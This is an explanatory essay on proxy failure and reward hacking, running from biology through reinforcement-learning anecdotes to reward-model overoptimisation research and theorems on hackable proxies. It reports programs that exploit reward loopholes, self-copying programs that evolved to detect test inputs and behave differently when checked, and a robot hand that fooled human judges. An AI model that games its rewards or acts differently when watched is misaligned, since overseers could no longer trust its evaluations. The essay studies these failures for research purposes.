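Many addicts pay for treatment and try repeatedly to stop, which is hard to explain unless they also want something that their drug-taking does not serve. This is a problem for some economists, who would deny that anything has failed. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's choices reflect his preferences like anyone else's. If choices define what a person wants, the proxy and the goal cannot differ.

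The biology in this account was well established before John and colleagues wrote about it; they add the comparison with schools and markets. They suggest that calling addiction a brain disease may draw attention away from its social and economic causes. That may be right, but it does not follow from the comparison, since a doctor could also treat a faulty proxy with medicine. They also mention that most people restrain such impulses every day and that events in childhood and adolescence affect who becomes addicted, so a drug's effect on dopamine is only part of the explanation.

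Fooling one of the body's measures can be useful. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, binds to the tongue's receptors for sweetness and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. Sweetness evolved as a sign of energy in food, but in a diet drink it no longer indicates any. Someone trying to lose weight buys the drink for that reason, so whether the proxy has failed depends on whose goal is considered.

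### Mate choice and its critics

Biologists who study how animals choose mates disagree about the same question. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males. The red often comes from carotenoids, pigments whose display may depend on a male's health, so females can use the colour as a proxy for the male's quality. Some male fish have evolved the ability to make other pigments, which may take fewer resources. Some male birds have feathers whose structure interacts with light to make them look more colourful without extra pigment. John and colleagues count these as proxy failures, because a female cannot always tell what makes a male red. These traits spread without any male planning it, because males that happened to look redder left more offspring.

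Their best-known example is the peacock's tail. In 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher explained how a preference for long tails could sustain itself. Sons inherit their fathers' long tails, and daughters inherit their mothers' preference for them. Once most peahens have this preference, a peahen that mates with a short-tailed male has sons that few females want. Tails can then keep getting longer over generations even if their length is unrelated to a male's health. Biologists call this process runaway selection.

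One of the commentaries published alongside the article objects that runaway selection is not a proxy failure. There is a good case for this. Evolution favours peahens that leave many descendants, and as long as other females prefer long tails, a long-tailed mate gives a peahen sons that attract many mates. His tail is then a fairly reliable guide to how many grandchildren she will have. It misleads her only if the goal is something else, such as sons that easily escape predators.

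John and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that any claim of failure depends on the goal, and that runaway tails count as failures if signals are supposed to indicate fitness. But that makes the peacock weak evidence for a general tendency of proxies to fail, because the observer supplies the goal, whereas officials and parents can at least say what they wanted from a school test.

The commentary makes the same objection to John and colleagues' example of newborn marsupials. In one opossum species, a researcher saw 18 young race for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for quality, and the newborns' very strong forearms as a way of beating the test. But a newborn that cannot reach a teat will die, so it also needs strong forearms to survive.

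The commentary proposes warning colours as a better example. Many poisonous or stinging animals have bright markings that predators avoid, and harmless species have evolved to look like them. A predator's goal of avoiding poison does not depend on what other predators prefer. It loses a meal when it leaves a harmless insect alone, but ignoring the colours could kill it, so predators can keep heeding the signal even if it is often false.

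Regulators sometimes respond by requiring more of the signal. In early pregnancy, primate mothers once relied on one of their own hormones as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it. Over many generations, embryos came to produce enormous amounts of this hormone, and mothers came to require that much. John and colleagues compare this to grade inflation in schools.

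### Programs that found the easy points

Programmers can usually say what they wanted, and they can read the exact rule that produced the reward. It is therefore easier to tell whether a proxy has failed in a simple learning program than in peacocks. The programs in the historical cases below were far simpler than current language models.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes how they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Circles of a certain size are also very stable for a bicycle.

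In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a red brick and put it on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of a point on the red brick, and in one version that point was on the underside. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised the underside by the thickness of the brick and earned the reward without any lifting.

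*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, describes a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, as human players try to do, but as a proxy they rewarded it with the game's own points, which are given for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

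Programs that evolve by selection have produced similar results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects dozens of stories from researchers. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures by selecting those that reached a target. He hoped they would walk or crawl there, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over and landed on it. Sims had to make taller creatures start further away.

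In another of their stories, Charles Ofria was studying mutation in small programs that copy themselves. To keep them from evolving faster copying, he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The programs had evolved to hold back their copying when they received the test's fixed inputs, so they passed. When Ofria removed those clues, programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, at random, and some passed by luck. The test began as an audit measure but became a proxy once he used it to select which programs survived.

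None of these programs had any idea of what its makers wanted, so the cases show that a proxy can fail without intent. They do not show how often this happens, because researchers retell the funny failures and are less likely to mention a program that learns to finish the race. Most of these failures were also easy to see. Anyone who watches the boat burn can tell that it is not winning, and the programmers could change the reward the same day. A parent looking at a rising test score cannot see as directly what the child has learned.

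### A bonus that cancels around a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm had a good reason to reward progress. A program rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may take a very long time to get there once, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Programmers therefore often add small bonuses along the way, a practice called *shaping*. The bonuses are a proxy for progress, and the program controlling the bicycle collected them without making progress toward its goal.

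Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add such bonuses safely in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The programmer gives every state a number, called its *potential* and written Φ. The number can be a rough guess at how close the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting γ is 1, and the bonus is simply the change in potential. A move to a better state earns a bonus, and a move back costs exactly as much.

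The table compares two bonuses in a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 2 and 5 and no discounting. One, like the first bicycle reward, rewards progress but does not penalize backward moves. The other is based on potential.

| Move | Bonus for progress only | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +2 | +2 |
| B to C | +3 | +3 |
| C back to A | 0 | −5 |
| One full lap | +5 | 0 |

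A hundred laps earn 500 points under the first rule and nothing under the second. The points cancel whatever numbers are chosen, because the second rule adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. The total for any route is therefore the last state's potential minus the first's.

If the program can also reach a finish from C, with a potential of 6 and a main reward of 10, going straight there gives 16 points under either rule. Under the progress-only rule, doing one lap first gives 21 points and doing two gives 26, so the program scores more by putting off the finish. Under the potential rule, the total is 16 however many laps it makes. The bonus still helps the program find its way, but it adds the same amount to every route and so doesn't change which one is best. If there are several possible endings, the programmer has to give them all the same potential, or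 the bonus will favour some over others.

Ng and his co-authors proved that such a bonus never changes which policies are best, with or without discounting. They also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some task in which it leads the program to a worse policy. A programmer who knows the task well may still be able to use another kind of bonus safely.

Because the bonus is guaranteed to leave the ranking of policies unchanged, it also preserves any mistake in the main reward. In the example above, the main reward is 10 for both the direct route and one with ten laps, so it doesn't favor the direct route. A programmer who wants a quick finish has to build that into the main reward, for instance by subtracting a point for every move.

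The bonus caused the bicycle's problem, so a potential based on distance to the goal would have removed the gain from circling. A potential based on distance to the finish line would not have fixed CoastRunners, because the boat would have gained and lost the same amount on each lap of the lagoon and still collected the points for three targets. Its programmers would have had to reward finishing the race.

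## Reward models: learning one score from human comparisons, 2017 to 2023

A programmer can write a rule to check whether a boat has finished a race, but nobody has written one to check whether a summary is good. Researchers long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, but critics found that these counts agreed poorly with human judgement. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues tried another approach with simulated robots and video games. They asked people to choose between two short clips, trained a network to predict the choices, and used its output as the reward. Such a network is called a *reward model*.

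In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied this approach to summaries of Reddit posts. Developers soon used the same steps to train general assistants, so the summaries are a useful example of the method.

### From choices to a score

Stiennon and colleagues hired people to read a post and pick the better of two summaries. The summaries came from several sources, including the policy being trained and the person who wrote the post. The researchers released about 65,000 of these comparisons.

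To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number for each post and summary. They then needed a link between these numbers and people's choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If summary A has score r_A and summary B has score r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

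1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two summaries have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring summary's chance is 73 per cent with a lead of 1 point, 88 per cent with a lead of 2 and 95 per cent with a lead of 3. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the original posters' summaries averaged 0.

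At first the scores are close to random. Training improves them by reducing a *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted each choice:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the summary the person picked).

Suppose the model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.2, which gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training on each comparison raises the picked summary's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the total loss is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B.

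The score therefore reflects how consistently people choose one summary over another, which can differ from how much better that summary is. If 95 readers in 100 find A slightly clearer than B, A should lead by about 3 points. If B contains a dangerous error that A avoids, but only 60 readers in 100 notice it and the other 40 prefer B, A should lead by only 0.4.

### What one number cannot record

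Summaries vary in accuracy, completeness and clarity, but a person who picks one of two summaries gives no reason. Suppose summary A is rated 9 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, summary B is rated 5 for accuracy and 9 for completeness, and the people comparing them care equally about both qualities. A reward model trained on their choices would then give A and B the same score, so a reader who needs accuracy most couldn't use the score to choose between them.

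Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this loss of detail "compression". Many different outputs get the same score, possibly including a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one. They suggest that strong training pushes a policy into these blind spots, where a high score is easier to get. Later researchers have examined particular qualities that suffer, such as brevity.

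The score also combines the judgments of people who disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that the researchers on their project agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time on a sample of comparisons, and that the hired raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. The mismatch had been worse in an earlier project, whose policy produced summaries that the raters thought good and the researchers thought fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback.

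In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans examines what happens if a developer's priorities change after training. He treats the reward as a weighted sum of several qualities, with weights that reflect those priorities. If the new weights make a different output best, a model trained hard enough on the old weights will do worse than a system that keeps the original model and picks among its outputs at the time of use. Such a system is practical only if there is time to generate many outputs for each request. Gans also proves that training cannot lower average quality if the priorities stay fixed and the reward measures quality correctly.

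### The reward minus a penalty

Once the reward model is ready, the developer stops updating it and trains the policy by reinforcement learning to write summaries with higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the score alone as the reward. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

reward = score − β × log(new probability / starting probability).

The two probabilities are how likely the trained policy and the starting policy are to write that summary. If the starting policy would write it once in 1,000 attempts and the trained policy writes it once in 10, the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over everything the trained policy writes is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and is zero if the policy has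 not changed.

The penalty discourages the policy from giving much the same answer every time. It also keeps the outputs similar to the reward model's training data, which matters because a reward model trained only on sensible summaries may give an absurd one almost any score.

This training worked well for summaries. People preferred the summaries of a trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original posters' summaries 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43 per cent. People also preferred summaries from policies trained on the reward model to summaries from policies trained on ROUGE.

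The trained policies had learned to write longer summaries, which explained part of their success. When length was adjusted for, people's preference for the trained policies' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, although they still preferred those of a larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65 per cent of the time. Raters also audited the summaries by marking coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately on a seven-point scale. The trained policies did better than the imitating models on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger policy's summaries got full marks for overall quality 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the posters' own. This is good evidence of a real improvement, but people supplied both the training comparisons and the marks, so the audit could miss anything that such raters tend to overlook.

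### A worked example with three answers

The penalty's strength, β, sets the optimisation pressure, with a smaller β meaning more pressure. If training succeeds completely, the policy produces each answer in proportion to

starting share × exp(score / β).

Gans uses this formula in an example with three possible answers to one question. The starting policy gives answers A and B 49 per cent of the time each, and answer C 2 per cent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because its scores partly reflect an irrelevant feature that is strongest in C. Gans gives only the starting average quality, 0.743, and the value it approaches as β shrinks, 0.4. The values of β in the table were chosen for this report, and all the figures beside them were calculated from his formula.

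| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL divergence | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.918 | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 3.90 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

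The average score rises with each row, but average quality rises and then falls. Moderate pressure mainly replaces B with A, which the reward model correctly scores 0.14 higher. C scores only 0.02 higher than A and is rare at first, so this difference has little effect until β falls to about 0.02. As β falls further, C becomes the most common. Between the last two rows, the average score rises by less than 0.02 while average quality falls by almost half. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well through behaviour that does not serve the goal.

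Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88 across the starting policy's answers, so a developer who checked the reward model on those answers would have little warning. The outcome depends on which answer has the highest score. If C scored 0.60 instead of 0.64, A would have the highest score, and increasing the pressure would bring average quality close to 0.9.

### A large model in place of people

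The example gives the true quality of each answer. To draw the same curve for a real policy, researchers would have to ask people to judge its outputs at many stages of training, which is expensive. Researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy training but had rarely measured the decline carefully.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI avoided the cost of having people judge outputs by using a model instead. This *gold* model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally trained on human comparisons, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then trained policies on the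 proxies and recorded the gold score at every stage.

They applied pressure in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more pressure. In the three-answer example, the answer chosen from 4 has an average quality of 0.84, but the answer chosen from 100 averages only 0.47, because 87 per cent of batches of 100 contain the bad answer C. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for 2 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

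Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues called the second stage *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where raising the proxy score still advances the goal.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues looked for simple formulas to describe the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the rise in the gold score was close to

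d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. Coefficient a describes how fast quality improves at the start, and b describes how strongly the improvement bends downwards. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples.

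Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Their formula for reinforcement learning implies an infinitely steep rise near the start, which cannot be right, but the alternatives they tried fitted less well.

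"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects the coefficients to two of the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. It attributes part of the shortfall in a to the regressional effect, which comes from noise in the proxy. If that noise followed a bell curve, this effect could not make the gold score fall. The paper attributes b mainly to the extremal effect, because the outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but the experiments do not isolate the two causes.

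Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and a much larger one before that score began to fall. A KL divergence that is safe with one method can therefore be harmful with the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

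A stronger KL penalty stopped the policy moving away from its starting point sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher than without a penalty. In this setting the penalty worked like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks and weaker overoptimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size changed them by a similar amount. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every size and let only *b* shrink. A larger reward model therefore delayed the decline but did not speed up early progress per unit of *d*.

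More comparisons also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the result, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues expected that their curves might not hold for policies that could.

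The reinforcement-learning formula also gives an estimate of the gain from collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. If the developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score would rise by b × d × log k. The shortfall from noise would remain. Gao and colleagues derived this estimate from their curves and did not test it.

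### What the gold model cannot show

These experiments measure the gap between a small reward model and a large "gold" model, not the gap between raters' choices and what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues point to the 2017 work with simulated robots, where a robotic hand learned to make human judges think it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those judgements would have given this behaviour a high score, so the experiment would have recorded no failure.

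Another weakness is that a rising gold score does not always mean a better answer, as one of the paper's examples shows. A policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy with 12 million parameters picked among its answers. From 10 answers, the proxy picked the correct one, "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a long sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. This is only one riddle, whereas the paper's curves average over many questions.

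The gold model and the proxies were all versions of the same kind of language model, so they may share errors that people would not make. If so, the experiment would understate how far the proxies depart from human judgement. The gold model's choices were also always consistent, which would have made them easier to learn than people's choices.

### What later experiments confirm and correct

Later researchers found the same rise and fall with other methods and larger models, but they also mostly used a model to judge quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that overoptimisation also occurs when a policy is trained directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. They measured quality by how often OpenAI's language model GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the training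 data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the results do not establish Gao's formula as the best fit.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They suppose that the qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve, that a developer has M comparisons, and that the policy may move no further than a KL divergence of K. The greatest possible improvement then grows roughly as

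√(the smaller of K and log M).

The K in this formula accounts for the square root in Gao's curves. Choosing among more random draws from a bell curve brings steadily smaller gains, and the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. The log M arises because a developer with few comparisons knows little about which answers are best, however far the policy moves. To double the improvement where data is the limit, a developer would need to raise the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, from 1,000 to about a trillion. The useful KL divergence also grows slowly, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles it.

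Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of ten proxies of the smallest size, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach. The square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M itself explained 57.1 per cent. Only the larger proxies gave clear evidence for the square root over plain log M. The pattern held, with a looser fit, when the researchers made the gold model's choices random enough to change about a third of them. The formula limits how much quality can improve, so it explains why gains stop but not why quality then falls. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

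The newest experiments study *generative* reward models, which are language models that write out their judgement instead of producing a score from an added layer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) confirms that larger reward models lead to better policies as judged by a gold model, even when the reward model is already larger than the policy. Reward models that reasoned before judging did better on a fixed set of test comparisons, but this advantage usually reversed once policies were trained on them. Some reward models also produced better policies when researchers stopped the reward model's training partway. These results count against Gao and colleagues' suspicion, for which they had found weak evidence, that reward models that predict comparisons equally well withstand optimisation equally well. Besides checking accuracy on test comparisons, a developer choosing a reward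 model therefore has to train a policy on each candidate and judge the policy's answers some other way.

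## Under what conditions an incomplete proxy does harm: results from 2020 to 2026

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, as policies scored higher on the reward model, quality rose at first and then fell. In Andhra Pradesh, paying for test scores improved results even in subjects that earned no bonus. Since 2020, several groups of theorists have tried to prove when a proxy that leaves something out must do harm. Their answers depend largely on what they count as harm. Showing that a proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start is a much stronger criticism than showing that the outcome falls short of the best one possible.

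### Limited resources and a missing feature

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of features that a person cares about. More of any feature is better, but each uses up a limited resource and has a minimum level. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy cannot rise any further.

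Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose some unmentioned feature were above its minimum in the final state. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the resource, which the machine could use to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the machine would not have stopped at that state.

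Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four features, and users' limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the true value is highest, at 20, when each feature is at 5. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the proxy is highest when those two are at about 7.07 and the others are at zero, which gives a true value of about 14.1. In the researchers' own simulation, the true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features were included in the proxy.

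The theorem requires every feature to use some resource, which is not always the case. In the Indian trial, the extra science that pupils learned seems to have been a by-product of their progress in reading and maths. Removing it would have freed no teaching time, so the proof does not apply to it.

It is also not always bad for an unmentioned feature to reach its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that such a state "may not even be suboptimal", so they add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any chosen level of true value, the states that the resource allows with at least that value form a closed and bounded set when the features' lower limits are ignored. Anyone who keeps moving in one direction must therefore eventually run out of the resource or drop below the chosen level. Under some further technical assumptions, the condition holds if, for example, each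 feature adds less value per unit of resource as it increases.

Maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level if compactness holds and some feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. Without compactness, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this is not guaranteed.

### Neth's example and his two conditions

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His main example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

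2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has both features at about 3.32, which gives a true value of 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is 0 and x is about 4.25, because 2^4.25 is about 19 and 2^0 is 1.

Suppose the machine starts with both features at 3. The table follows one route it could take.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
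|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the machine uses spare resource, so x rises without any loss of y. After that, each further gain in x requires giving up more and more y. The last 0.08 of x reduces y by one unit. Overall, the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

If the machine starts with both features at 2, it ends in the same place, but the true value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one start leads to a loss and the other to a gain. The second start leads to a gain only because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −10, x would end at about 4.32 and the true value at about −5.68, lower than at either start.

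Neth also finds compactness too strict, because it can never hold when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If an S-shaped curve is used to convert the true value to a scale from 0 to 1, the start at (3, 3) scores 0.998 and the final state 0.986. The states keep the same order, and maximising x does the same kind of damage, but compactness no longer holds. This objection is convincing, since a change of scale should not decide whether a proxy has failed.

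In another of his examples, maximizing the proxy also maximizes the true value. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of the resource therefore adds twice as much true value when it goes to y as when it goes to x. Neither x nor y can fall below zero. A machine that starts at x = 3 and y = 2 and maximizes the proxy moves to x = 0 and y = 5. This reduces x, which the proxy omits, to its minimum, but raises the true value from 7 to 10, the highest possible.

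Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best state, because it drives all unmentioned features to their minimum.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

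In the main example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, because the best state has y = 3.32. Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. In the example where the two peak together, neither condition holds.

Neth also measures the loss from maximising the proxy. In the main example, the loss is about 2.4 compared with the best state and 1.75 compared with the start at (3, 3). Finding out the true value and maximising that instead would therefore be worth up to about 2.4.

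Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem already guarantees that the unmentioned feature will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance adds that any such state is worse than the start. The condition is still useful because people can debate whether it holds in a real case. A city would have to consider whether its schools would be worse than they are today if children never read a book by choice, however high their scores rose. The answer is probably yes where most children already read well, but it may be no where teachers are often absent and few children can read at all.

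### Rewards that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a stronger guarantee, that improving the proxy never lowers the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. But if the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

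A proxy can also be safe when it gives equal points to rooms of unequal value. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. On the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen, a policy that always cleans just the attic scores 1, which is also its value to the owner. A policy that cleans the attic on nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day averages 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 in value to the owner, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite orders.

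Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random mixture of actions is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The potential-based bonuses that Ng and his co-authors devised are harmless because they leave the ranking unchanged, but a proxy that ignores part of the goal is usually hackable. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, are considered. If the choice is among a finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and still tells some of them apart.

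The theorems cover environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Their main weakness is a very broad definition of "hackable". A proxy counts as hackable if it gives a low score to some excellent policy, even one that training would never discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never cause harm.

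A later definition is closer to what most people mean by failure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some ordinary policy, such as typical human driving. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the ordinary one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition in its proofs, calls it less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. In Neth's main example, the start at (3, 3) would lead to reward hacking in this sense, but the start at (2, 2) would not.

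### Where the curve turns

Laidlaw's definition concerns only where a policy ends up. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the true reward may rise first and fall later. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Described this way, all possible policies form a solid, many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Any reward rises fastest in one fixed direction through this shape, so the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two differ.

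In a two-dimensional version, someone is walking in a fenced field. The proxy rises fastest 20 degrees north of east and the true reward rises fastest 10 degrees south of east, so the angle between them is 30 degrees. Each step in the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.87. Then the walker reaches the eastern fence, which runs north to south. The only way to keep raising the proxy is to turn north along the fence. Each step now raises the proxy by only 0.34 and lowers the true reward by 0.17.

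If the true reward had pointed 10 degrees north of east, each step after the same turn would have raised it by 0.17. The fence causes the fall only when the proxy and the true reward point to opposite sides of the direction straight at the fence. If the shape has more sides, the route turns more often, and each turn brings a new risk of a fall. The proxy also gains less per step as the route continues, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely later on. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall less likely.

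If the angle is at most θ, training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per step, as a share of the fastest possible gain, drops below sin θ. In the field, θ is 30 degrees and sin θ is 0.5, so the walker should stop at the fence, where this share drops to 0.34. This stopping rule is cautious. If the true reward pointed 10 degrees north of east, a walker who knew only that the angle was at most 30 degrees would stop at the same place and miss some further gains.

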